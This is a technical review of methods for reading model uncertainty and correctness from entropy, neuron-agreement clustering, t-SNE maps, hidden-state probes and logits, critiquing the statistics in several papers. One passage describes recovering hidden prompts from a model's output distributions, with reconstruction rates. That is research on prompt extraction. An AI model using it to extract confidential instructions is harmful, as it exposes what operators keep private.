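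Top-k energy can indicate which of two large sets of problems is harder for the model, but it is a poor guide to the difficulty of a single problem. Jin and colleagues nevertheless used it on individual problems, to choose worked examples that matched each new problem in difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% under an established method of choosing examples, a difference of seven problems out of 500.

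### How sparse hidden states can accompany more activated neurons

The sparsity results appear to conflict with the activated-neuron counts. Harder inputs concentrate the last hidden state in fewer entries, but Chen and colleagues found that higher-entropy text activates more distinct neurons.

The likely explanation is that top-k energy describes one vector at one position, whereas the activated-neuron count reflects how much the set of activated neurons changes across the 32 tokens of a chunk. Because every token contributes about 500 neurons, concentration at a single token does not directly affect the count.

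Vectors with four entries show that concentration and turnover can vary separately:

| Vectors at three successive tokens | Energy in the largest entry | Number of entries that are largest at some token |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1, 1) | 57% | 1 |
| (2, 1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2, 1) | 57% | 3 |
| (4, 1, 1, 1), (4, 1, 1, 1), (4, 1, 1, 1) | 84% | 1 |
| (4, 1, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1, 1), (1, 1, 4, 1) | 84% | 3 |

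A model's activations on a hard problem could resemble the last row, with a few large entries at every token but different ones from token to token.

Difficulty also differs from entropy. A request to name any fruit is easy, but it has many good answers, so the first token of the answer may have high entropy. A model that has learned a common misconception may answer a hard question wrongly with very low entropy. Jin and colleagues related sparsity to difficulty, and Chen and colleagues related their count to entropy, so their results could conflict only if harder inputs also produced higher entropy.

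Researchers could test this explanation by taking all the measurements together on one model. They would generate several responses to each of many problems of known difficulty. At every token, they would record next-token entropy, the last hidden state and the neurons' contributions. They could then calculate concentration and turnover for both the hidden state's entries and the neurons.

The explanation would gain support if hard problems came with both a sparse last hidden state at the end of the prompt and high neuron turnover in the response, and if turnover still rose with entropy among responses to the same problem. It would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if the same property changed in opposite directions in the hidden state and the neurons. For example, on hard problems the last hidden state might become sparser while the neurons' contributions at the end of the prompt became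 more evenly spread. The conflict would then come from a difference between the two parts of the model rather than the difference between concentration and turnover.

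## Whether clusters of activation patterns are lost

Two responses can activate the same number of neurons without activating the same ones, so Chen and colleagues also compared which neurons each response activates. They concluded that responses cluster by which neurons they activate, and that entropy can't represent this structure. Their evidence for the clusters is a two-dimensional map, made with a method that can make weak clusters look strong.

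### The map of responses

The map depends on the Jaccard similarity between activated-neuron sets. For two sets A and B, it is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical sets have a similarity of 1, and sets with nothing in common have a similarity of 0. If one response activated only neurons 1 to 4 and another only neurons 3 to 6, they would share two of the six neurons activated in total, so their similarity would be 0.33.

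Chen and colleagues computed these similarities for Qwen3-4B-Think's responses to AIME 2024 problems. They then used t-SNE to plot the responses in two dimensions, with similar responses close together, and coloured each point by the response's mean entropy. The points formed visible clusters, but the colours didn't match them. Responses in one cluster could have different entropies, and responses in different clusters could have the same entropy.

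Suppose some solutions to a geometry problem use coordinates and others use angles, and both groups have mean entropies between 0.3 and 0.6. Then you can't tell from an entropy of 0.45 which method a response used. This loss is unsurprising, because one number could identify the cluster only if the clusters' entropy ranges didn't overlap. It is harder to show that the clusters exist and that knowing a response's cluster would help anyone.

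Chen and colleagues don't state how many problems the entropy map covers. They write the similarity formula for responses to a single prompt, but the experiment includes 64 responses to each of 30 problems. They identify only one map as showing a single prompt, and it is a separate map coloured by correctness.

If the entropy map covers several problems, each cluster may simply correspond to one problem, since a question about circles and one about probability involve different words and neurons. Losing this information wouldn't matter, because anyone judging a response already knows which question it answers. If the map covers a single problem, the clusters might correspond to different lines of reasoning, which would be more useful to know.

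### How t-SNE can exaggerate clusters

The program t-SNE doesn't try to reproduce distances. For each point i, it converts the squared distances to all other points into probabilities of being a neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum covers every point except i. The user chooses an effective number of neighbours, and the program adjusts each σᵢ until point i has roughly that many. It then calculates a second set of probabilities in a similar way from the points' positions on the plane, and moves the points to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets.

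The formula is a softmax of negative squared distances, so adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the result. Multiplying all distances by a constant has no effect either, because σᵢ adjusts to compensate. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses these properties to prove that even a perfectly clustered map can come from data with almost no separation between clusters.

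They measured separation with the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all points is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when there is hardly any separation. Here are two imaginary sets of responses, with distance defined as 1 minus the Jaccard similarity:

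| | Similarity within a cluster | Similarity between clusters | Squared distances | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong clusters | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 and 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Weak clusters | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.3364 and 0.36 | 0.03 |

The squared distances in the second row equal those in the first multiplied by 0.0393, plus 0.3348. Both rows therefore give the same neighbour probabilities, and t-SNE can produce the same map for both. Chen and colleagues published no silhouette score or table of similarities that would distinguish the two cases.

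Maps are also unstable when all the distances are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at equal distances from one another and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Different changes led t-SNE to produce very different maps. In another test, they drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the points, the clusters disappeared from the map.

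Chen and colleagues also observed that, on their map for a single prompt, incorrect responses tended to lie at the edges of clusters. But a response's position on a t-SNE map is a poor guide to how unusual its activations are. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't place one point extremely far from all the others, however unusual it is. In a financial dataset with 5,050 users, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters in with everyone else, while principal component analysis, a simpler method that preserves large distances better, kept most of the fraudsters separate from the other users.

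Clusters visible in a t-SNE map can still be real. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves that t-SNE displays well-separated clusters under certain standard assumptions, but *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples of clear clusters that t-SNE fails to display. A clustered map is a good reason to check the original distances, but it can't replace that check.

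### Set size and shared wording

Differences in set size can affect the map even if the distances are reliable. A set of 5,000 neurons and a set of 10,000 can't have a Jaccard similarity above 0.5, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Two sets of 10,000 reach 0.5 by sharing only 6,667 neurons.

Size also affects how much two sets overlap by chance. Suppose each response activated a random selection of the model's neurons:

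| Share of neurons that each response activates | Expected Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0.05 |
| 10% and 50% | 0.09 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.33 |

A response's set can only grow as the response gets longer, so long responses would look similar even if their content had nothing in common. The map could therefore partly sort responses by length.

However, the count of activated neurons correlates with entropy, so if the map depended mainly on set size, its colours should show some pattern. Chen and colleagues saw no clear pattern. Set size may have little influence on their map, or the correlation, which they measured over chunks of 32 tokens, may be weak across whole responses.

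Shared wording could also cause the clusters. A neuron's contribution depends on the token the model produces, so two responses that often use "triangle" and "angle" will probably share many neurons at those tokens. Responses could then cluster by vocabulary, and a program that only counted words might find the same clusters.

Clusters of wording don't necessarily correspond to ways of reasoning. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) reports clustering 2,000 reasoning texts about logic problems by their wording, with the numbers masked so that they couldn't reveal the problem. The best silhouette score was only 0.088, whereas well-separated clusters typically score above 0.5. The weak clusters followed recurring phrases such as "clause frequency" and did not cleanly match the strategy labels that another language model had already assigned to the texts.

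### A test without a map

A direct test would take responses to one problem, cut them to the same number of tokens, and look for clusters in the table of similarities itself. The silhouette score would then measure how separate the clusters are. But clustering programs search for the grouping that fits best, so they usually find some apparent separation even in random data.

Researchers could correct for this with a null model, which is randomised data that keeps the features they want to rule out as causes. They would pick two responses, find a neuron that only the first activated and a neuron that only the second activated, and swap them. Many such swaps would randomise the combinations of neurons while preserving how many neurons each response has and how many responses each neuron occurs in. If the real similarities gave a higher silhouette score than nearly all of 1,000 randomised versions,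 neither the number of neurons per response nor how often particular neurons occur could explain the clusters.

The next step is to measure how much of the variation in entropy the clusters account for. Let sᵢ be the mean entropy of response i, m the overall mean, and m_c the mean over the n_c responses in cluster c. The share is

η² = Σ_c n_c (m_c − m)² / Σᵢ (sᵢ − m)²

Suppose one cluster contains responses with entropies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and another contains 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both means are 0.5, so η² is 0. If the clusters instead contained 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, η² would be 0.93, and each response's cluster could be identified from its entropy. Chance alone can make η² positive. When 64 responses are sorted at random into five clusters, η² averages 4/63, or about 0.06.

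A low η² means little unless the clusters are real, because random labels would also explain almost none of the variation in entropy. To test whether the clusters only reflect wording, researchers could measure how similar the responses' tokens are and check whether the neuron clusters remain among responses with equally similar text. They could also leave the produced token out of the contribution formula and select neurons by activation alone.

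*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) includes one of these controls, for position. It clusters hidden states, averaged over each sentence, from the reasoning of language models that choose actions. To check that the clusters did not just reflect progress through the text, the study compared each sentence in which a model committed to an action with a sentence at a matched position in the same decision.

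The choice of clustering method also mattered there. HDBSCAN, which leaves points outside dense groups unassigned, classed 77.1% of the sentences as noise. The main analysis used K-means, which assigns every point to a cluster even if there are no dense groups. The same clusters were more common where a model revised its action, whether the revision made the action better or worse.

### Clusters in hidden states

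Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, found that hidden states differ between correct and incorrect responses. For each response, they calculated the difference between the hidden states at the start and end of the model's reasoning, in every layer. They averaged these differences over 10,000 correct responses and separately over 10,000 incorrect ones, and called the two averages centroids. The method classes a new response as correct if its difference is closer to the centroid of the correct responses.

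How well this works depends on what one compares it with. Someone who always guessed the more common outcome, judging by each model's average accuracy, would do nearly as well on one of the two models:

| Model and test | Always guessing the more common outcome | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 80.9% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 85.2% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 81.1% |
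| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 77.7% |

These figures combine responses to different problems, so part of the success may come from recognising hard problems. For a fairer test, Liang and colleagues took 64 responses to each question and picked the one closest to the correct centroid. Across three models and three test sets, the chosen response beat the average response in eight of nine cases. It beat a majority vote in four, tied in two and did worse in three.

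This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that responses form separate clusters. Correctness labels defined the two groups in advance, and any group has a centroid. For example, if two groups of equal size have normally distributed values on one measurement, with means two standard deviations apart, choosing the nearer mean gives 84% accuracy. Yet the combined data have a single peak, so someone without the labels would see only one cluster.

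Liang and colleagues also report that the centroids move further apart in deeper layers. But hidden states usually get longer with depth, since every block adds to them, so the distance between centroids could grow without the groups overlapping any less. The separation also seems to depend on training. For two models trained by imitating correct solutions, reranking responses by the model's own hidden states barely matched a majority vote or did worse. Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning separates the groups because it penalises wrong answers.

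Clustering without labels has given weaker results. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) describes applying K-means to hidden states from responses with and without false statements. Even with the number of clusters that best separated the two kinds of response, there was no obvious pattern, though two clusters had a slightly higher rate of false statements than the rest.

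Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, turned each response to a question into a vector, grouped the vectors into clusters, and chose the response nearest the centre of the largest cluster. On MATH500, this raised accuracy by up to 17 percentage points compared with choosing a response at random.

But ignoring the clusters and choosing the response nearest the centre of all the vectors worked almost as well. Choosing the response furthest from that centre lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points when there were many responses. Good responses may therefore become gradually rarer with distance from one centre, without forming separate groups. Most of these experiments used vectors from a separate text-embedding model. Using the answering model's own final hidden state gave similar but usually slightly worse results.

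Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, measured how much activations add to the text. They grouped responses by final answer and scored each answer by a weighted sum of its share of the votes and the average similarity of the activations behind it. They also ran a version that measured similarity from the text alone. On multiple-choice questions where a model's responses disagreed, the gains over a majority vote were:

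| Model | Similarity of text | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.06 points | +1.84 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.84 points | +0.89 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | +1.07 points | +1.32 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | +0.55 points | +0.76 points |

The activations gave better results for every model, but the text alone accounted for more than half of each gain. Jiang and colleagues tuned both the layer and the weight for the activation version, but only the weight for the text version.

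### Choosing an answer by its neurons

Chen and colleagues turned their observations into a method called Neuron Agreement Decoding. It samples 64 responses to a question and chooses one by one of four rules:

- **Nearest neighbours:** choose the response with the highest total similarity to its k most similar responses.
- **Medoid:** choose the response with the highest total similarity to all the others.
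- **DBSCAN:** use a clustering program to find dense groups, then choose the medoid of the largest.
- **Fewest neurons:** choose the response with the smallest activated-neuron set, without comparing it to the others.

The nearest-neighbour and medoid rules can choose different responses. Suppose responses A and B have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.2 to each of the others. C has a similarity of 0.6 to both D and E, which have a similarity of 0.4 to each other. With k = 1, the nearest-neighbour rule chooses A or B because they are the most similar pair. The medoid rule chooses C, whose similarities add up to 1.6, compared with 1.4 for each of the others.

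Chen and colleagues applied all four rules both to complete responses and to the first 32 tokens. These are the percentages of AIME 2024 and 2025 problems answered correctly, with the 32-token results in brackets:

| Rule | Qwen3-4B-Think | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response | 74.6 | 70.6 | 51.7 |
| Majority vote | 86.7 | 78.3 | 66.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.0 (80.0) | 78.3 (78.4) | 55.0 (55.0) |
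| Medoid | 81.7 (81.7) | 75.0 (75.0) | 55.0 (55.0) |
| DBSCAN | 83.4 (81.7) | 73.3 (75.0) | 60.0 (55.0) |
| Fewest neurons | 85.0 (80.0) | 75.0 (76.7) | 61.7 (61.7) |

Every rule beat the average response, but the abstract's claim that the method matches majority voting is overstated for these problems. With complete responses, the three agreement rules tied with the vote once and lost eight times. The nearest-neighbour rule was one problem behind the vote out of 60 for Qwen3-4B-Think and seven behind for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It did better on the science questions of GPQA, where it tied with the vote for two models and was half a point ahead for the third.

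The results also provide little evidence that separate clusters matter. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the accuracy of DBSCAN, which identifies clusters, differed by only 0.5 to 1.1 points from that of the medoid rule, which does not. DBSCAN was more accurate for two models and the medoid rule for one.

Agreement could be especially useful for code, because a vote can't count two correct programs as the same answer if they are written differently. But on LiveCodeBench, all four rules did worse for Qwen3-4B-Think than the average response, which scored 61.9%. The nearest-neighbour rule scored 61.7%, DBSCAN 59.9%, the medoid rule 59.3% and the fewest-neurons rule 58.1%. The paper also gives a figure of 58.7% for that average, which the three agreement rules would beat.

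Across the three models and three code benchmarks, the agreement rules beat the average in 16 of 27 comparisons. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the method is consistently better than the average on code.

### Agreement after 32 tokens

Wording might explain the results from 32 tokens, though length can't. If two responses begin with the same 32 tokens, the model does the same computation for both, so their neuron sets match except for possible rounding differences. Agreement between openings may therefore partly measure how common an opening is. A rule that chose the most typical opening by its text would be a useful comparison.

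The early choice also worked less well on GPQA, where all three agreement rules scored 0.6 to 4.1 points below the average response for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that early selection reduces the number of generated tokens by about 98%. Nearly all of this reduction comes from completing one response instead of 64, which alone saves 98.4% if the responses are equally long. Choosing the response at random would save just as much, so only the accuracy of the chosen responses shows whether the neurons help.

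Using more of each response didn't reliably improve the choice. For Qwen3-4B-Think on AIME, the nearest-neighbour rule scored 86.7% with the first 4,096 tokens and 85.0% with complete responses, a difference of one problem.

### Comparing agreement with the scores

The tables in the October 2025 version compare the neuron rules only with the average response and, where possible, a majority vote. They don't include any rule that chooses a response by entropy or self-certainty, so they don't show that neuron patterns choose better answers than those scores do. The abstract of the version accepted by ICML in 2026 mentions only the same two comparisons.

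Ontalvilla and colleagues did compare agreement with self-certainty. On the HumanEval programming tasks, they chose one of 256 programs by each method:

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.0% | 83.5% |
| Highest self-certainty | 67.7% | 84.7% |
| Centre of the largest cluster | 70.1% | 88.1% |

For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, the accuracy of responses selected by self-certainty fell by about four points as the number of responses rose from 16 to 256. The cluster rule matched or beat self-certainty throughout. By contrast, Kang and colleagues found that the same model's self-certainty selections kept improving up to 64 responses on a set of mathematics problems.

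The clusters in this comparison came from text embeddings, so it doesn't show that activations hold information that self-certainty loses. The cluster rule also has an advantage unrelated to activations, because it compares all 256 responses, whereas self-certainty is computed for each response separately and so can't reflect how many others agree with that response. A comparison between neuron agreement and entropy would have the same problem. A fair test would combine entropy with agreement between the texts and check whether adding neuron agreement still improves the choice of response.

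### Choosing worked examples

To choose worked examples, Chen, Chen and colleagues clustered questions by the Jaccard similarity of the neurons that the model activated while answering them. They made as many clusters as they needed examples and took one question from each, based on how typical the question was and how many neurons it activated.

On MMLU-Pro, the method had the highest average accuracy for all four models, but usually by very little. These are averages over prompts with 5, 10, 20 and 30 examples, with standard deviations:

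| Way of choosing examples | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.249 ± 0.005 | 0.412 ± 0.015 | 0.325 ± 0.007 | 0.388 ± 0.079 |
| Highest entropy | 0.245 ± 0.005 | 0.430 ± 0.024 | 0.317 ± 0.007 | 0.394 ± 0.095 |
| Neuron clusters and count | 0.251 ± 0.005 | 0.452 ± 0.010 | 0.327 ± 0.007 | 0.418 ± 0.069 |

For both Llama models, the advantage over a random choice is 0.2 percentage points, well within the spread. Qwen3-8B's wide spread is harder to interpret because it covers prompts of different lengths. With the neuron method, the model's accuracy rose from 33.4% with five examples to 48.7% with 30, so much of the spread comes from the number of examples rather than chance.

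Entropy did better in some other tests. When Chen, Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B to classify feedback on student essays, choosing examples that covered the full range of entropies gave an accuracy of 67.1%, compared with 63.6% for the neuron method.

They also tested whether text would give equally useful clusters by replacing the neuron sets with text embeddings. The neuron sets had the highest average on all three datasets:

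| Basis for the clusters | MMLU-Pro | Essay feedback | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron sets | 0.418 | 0.711 | 0.858 |
| SimCSE text embeddings | 0.413 | 0.687 | 0.795 |
| Qwen text embeddings | 0.401 | 0.650 | 0.841 |

The ranking varied with the number of examples. On MMLU-Pro, SimCSE did better with five and 20 examples, while the neuron sets did better with 10 and 30. With five examples on the question-type dataset, both kinds of text embedding beat the neuron sets. The averages suggest that neuron sets can group questions in useful ways that these text embeddings do not, but none of these tests kept the neuron clusters and replaced the neuron count with entropy.

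## What can be read from hidden states but not from the scores

Clusters of neurons are hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance what each one represents. Other researchers have started from a known fact, such as the colour of an object in an image or an error planted in a calculation, and tried to recover it from both the hidden states and the output. Comparing the results shows more directly what information is missing from the output.

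### One question about an image

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) tested three vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Some of the images were photographs, and the rest were computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects. Each object in these scenes was a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. The models had to answer in one word whether the image contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere.

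The researchers recorded the hidden states and logits at the first token of the answer, then trained linear probes to recover facts about the image, most of which the model didn't need for its answer. Some probes received the hidden state from whichever layer worked best. Others received only logits, either the top two, which belong to "Yes" and "No", or those of a longer list of tokens. The researchers also blurred many of the images or added noise, which often changed a model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

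These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B on generated scenes that the probes had not seen in training:

| Fact to recover | Guessing | Hidden state | Top two logits | About 40 logits | About 550 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of blur or noise | 33% | 100% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| Object's colour | 12% | 85% | 14% | 84% | 85% |
| Object's shape | 33% | 100% | 37% | 87% | 100% |
| Object's material | 50% | 84% | 50% | 62% | 82% |
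| Object's size | 50% | 89% | 56% | 73% | 87% |
| Object's position (nine squares) | 11% | 37% | 11% | 18% | 35% |

Probes could recover almost nothing about the object from the top two logits, but nearly as much from 550 logits as from the hidden state. Part of this information comes from the question, which always names the shape and sometimes another property. But the probes could also recover colour, material and size, somewhat less accurately, when the question didn't mention them.

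The contrast was even sharper for photographs. When a model was asked about something else, probes of its hidden states were 93% to 94% accurate at detecting whether the photograph contained a person, depending on the model. Accuracy was 90% to 92% with several hundred logits, 58% to 62% with the top 20, and 50% with the top two, which is no better than guessing. Many commercial services show users only the top 20 logits.

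Fedzechkina and colleagues overstate how accurately probes can recover information from the top two logits. They conclude that these logits mainly contain information that changes the answer, such as the amount of noise, and that probes can recover it with high accuracy. But across the three models, probes on the top two logits identified the type of noise in the generated scenes only 37% to 51% of the time. Compared with always guessing the average, they reduced the squared error in estimating the amount of noise by less than a quarter.

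Some facts were also hard to recover from any list of logits. The researchers tested four properties of the objects in the background. For two of them, predictions from Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states were 65% and 67% accurate, but predictions from even 550 logits were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

### Where the loss happens

A yes-or-no question makes it easy to see why entropy would do no better than the top two logits. If "Yes" and "No" have nearly all the probability, then

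p(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

where m is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Entropy stays the same when two tokens swap probabilities, so here it depends only on the size of m. Even the answer depends only on the sign of m, as *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) points out for models restricted to two possible answers.

Self-certainty uses every logit, so it could vary with the colour of the sphere. But it is a single number, and many different facts could change it by the same amount. Fedzechkina and colleagues didn't test either score.

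The loss depends on more than how late in the computation one looks. In another test, the researchers used a tuned lens, which is trained to estimate the final logits from each layer's hidden state. They tracked only the "Yes" and "No" logits through all the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, which gave about 75 values. A linear probe on these values recovered the object's colour 62% of the time, compared with 85% for the same number of logits from the end of the model.

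In principle, the logits needn't lose anything that the last normalised hidden state contains. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, proved that the probabilities are enough to recover this state, up to a fixed linear transformation. The proof compares each token j with one reference token r:

log pⱼ − log pᵣ = (uⱼ − uᵣ) · h

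Here h is the normalised hidden state, and uⱼ and uᵣ are the tokens' vectors in the unembedding matrix. Each comparison gives one linear equation, so d comparisons determine a hidden state with d entries if the equations are independent.

Suppose the hidden state h is (2, 1) and three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their logits are 2, 1 and 0, and their probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The log-probabilities of the first two tokens exceed that of the third by 2 and 1, which are the entries of h. The entropy is 0.832, but (1, 2) and many other hidden states would give the same entropy.

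Nazir and colleagues used this result to reconstruct hidden prompts, the instructions that come before a model's response. They trained a second language model to write out the prompt from the recovered states. It reconstructed 24% of prompts exactly from the distribution for a single token of Llama 2 Chat's response. An earlier method, in *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), reconstructed 17% from the same kind of information. The new method reached 51% with the distributions for 64 tokens.

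On coding prompts from a different collection, only 3% of reconstructions from a single distribution were exact, compared with about 60% from 64 distributions. So even if a distribution determines the hidden state, a particular probe or trained model may not be able to read everything in it.

Together, these results suggest that much of the information loss comes from reducing the logits to one or a few numbers, and not only from converting the hidden state into logits. Someone with access to the logits but not the hidden states could therefore recover far more information than entropy or self-certainty provides.

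### What one component passes to the next

Many AI agents divide a task between components, each of which works from the previous one's result. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a component may rely too heavily on an unreliable result because it looks as finished as a reliable one. Suppose the first component gives three possible search queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. It sends the most probable query, but it would send the same one if the probabilities were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Sending the entropy too would reveal the difference, since it is 0.23 in the first case and 1.10 in the second.

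To test how much uncertainty different messages preserve, Shi and colleagues had Qwen-1.5B search the web and answer questions that require combining several facts. They sampled 20 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They then calculated the entropy of the groups' shares, known as semantic entropy, and labelled questions with widely varying answers as high-uncertainty. A predictor had to identify these questions from one of four kinds of message:

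| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a single uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written note about the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and information from the hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The hidden state has a clear advantage in AUROC. The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because about 79% of the 600 questions in a breakdown by difficulty were high-uncertainty. If the test questions had the same mix, labelling every question high-uncertainty would be more accurate than using the answer alone or the answer with a score, and about as accurate as using the written note.

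The experiment also doesn't show that a single number is too little to send. The labels come from semantic entropy, a single number, so a component that sent its semantic entropy would let the next component rank the questions almost perfectly. Computing semantic entropy would require 20 samples per question, whereas the hidden state is available after one. Shi and colleagues describe the score they sent as a compact, confidence-like signal and give no further detail, so the result may depend more on that score than on a general limit of single numbers.

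The labels measure how much one small model's answers vary, not whether those answers are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain. The comparison therefore supports sending information from the hidden state to preserve uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether the next component would make better decisions with that information.

### A planted error in a calculation

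*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested whether a model's hidden states and output scores reveal an error in its input. A program generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps each, then wrote 1,400 worked solutions. Of these, 500 were correct and 900 had an error planted in an earlier step, with later steps continuing from the wrong value.

For example, a problem might describe someone who has three boxes of four pens and gives away five pens. The correct chain has 12 pens after the first step and 7 at the end. If the planted error changes the 12 to 13, a model that subtracts correctly will get 8. There were five kinds of planted error: adding one to the correct value (as in this example), using the wrong operation, giving the wrong unit, multiplying the result by ten, and confusing a percentage with what remains of 100%.

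The researchers ran Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, the last both with and without extended reasoning. They trained a linear probe to tell whether the context contained a planted error, comparing correct and corrupted versions of the same problems. They also calculated six scores from the output probabilities:

- the highest entropy at any token
- the mean entropy
- the mean entropy of the first 20 tokens
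- the lowest probability of the top token at any position
- the mean gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens
- the mean negative log-probability of the tokens produced

The table shows how well the probe and the best of these scores detected the planted error. The last column shows how well the same probe predicted whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer. All values are AUROCs, and the probes read the hidden state of the last token.

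| Model | Probe detects the error | Best score detects the error | Probe predicts failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The scores' weakness at detection is unsurprising because they measure the model's confidence in the text it is producing. After "13 pens", a model can be quite confident that taking away five leaves eight, so entropy need not rise even if 13 was wrong.

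Some of the results for the scores also look unreliable. The highest entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for both Llama models, which would be unusual for a score that varies from one response to the next. The recorded value may have been the same for every response.

Even a correct comparison with six scores wouldn't show that the output probabilities contain no sign of the error. *Inside-Out* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model has hidden knowledge only if a method that uses its internal states outperforms every method that uses only its output probabilities. Goel and colleagues didn't train a probe on the logits. Such a probe might also have found the planted error, since long lists of logits revealed so much about the images.

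### Whether the probe only reads the text

The planted number is part of the text, so a probe might recognise wrong numbers without using anything the model worked out from them. Goel and colleagues tested two versions of this objection. First, they kept all versions of a problem together when they split the data, so that the probe couldn't succeed by remembering a problem from training. The AUROC changed by at most 0.003. Then they trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth. It scored at least 0.916 whichever kind they left out, and did worst on errors that added one to the right value or used the wrong operation.

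These controls rule out simple memorisation, but another result suggests that the text explains much of the probe's success. A probe already reached an AUROC of about 0.91 using the average of all the token vectors before the first layer. At that point the model has only looked up each token's vector, so the average reflects which tokens the text contains, not any calculation. The program drew its numbers from fixed lists, which may have made some correct results common and some wrong ones unusual, even in new problems.

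The last token alone gave 0.500 before the first layer and much more after it, so the model brings information about the earlier text into that token's hidden state. But that information could be the same clue that was available in the average. A classifier trained only on the text would be a useful control. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) included one when it probed for correct answers. The control's AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.78, close to the probe's 0.81.

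The hidden state contains information that the number was wrong, and the six scores hardly reflect it. This is true whether the model worked out the error by calculation or merely carried a clue from the text. The distinction matters more for the paper's title, because "knowing" suggests that the model has recognised the error.

### Why detecting the error didn't predict failure

The probe's failure to predict wrong answers is partly due to how it was tested. The test included only chains with a planted error, so a perfect error detector would give them all the same high value and score an AUROC of 0.5. The probe could have done better only if its values also reflected something else, such as how obvious the error was or how likely the model was to recover from it.

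The definition of failure makes the result harder to interpret. A case counted as a failure only if the model answered correctly without the planted error and wrongly with it. The models solved only 13% to 31% of the problems even without an error, so most non-failures were problems the model got wrong anyway. The AUROC therefore does not measure how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones.

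The test was also small, with 86 responses per model in each of three conditions. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B solved 11 of the 86 problems without a planted error and one with a planted error, so the error condition contains at most 11 failures on problems the model otherwise solved. If the prediction test used the same 86 problems, chance alone would give the AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.09. An AUROC of 0.50 would then rule out a strong relation but not a modest one.

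One output score, the gap between the top two probabilities, did slightly better than the probe at this task. Its AUROC was 0.585 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.49 and 0.53 for the probe. Its advantage may have little to do with the planted error, since only problems that the model could otherwise solve could count as failures, and the model may have been more or less confident on those.

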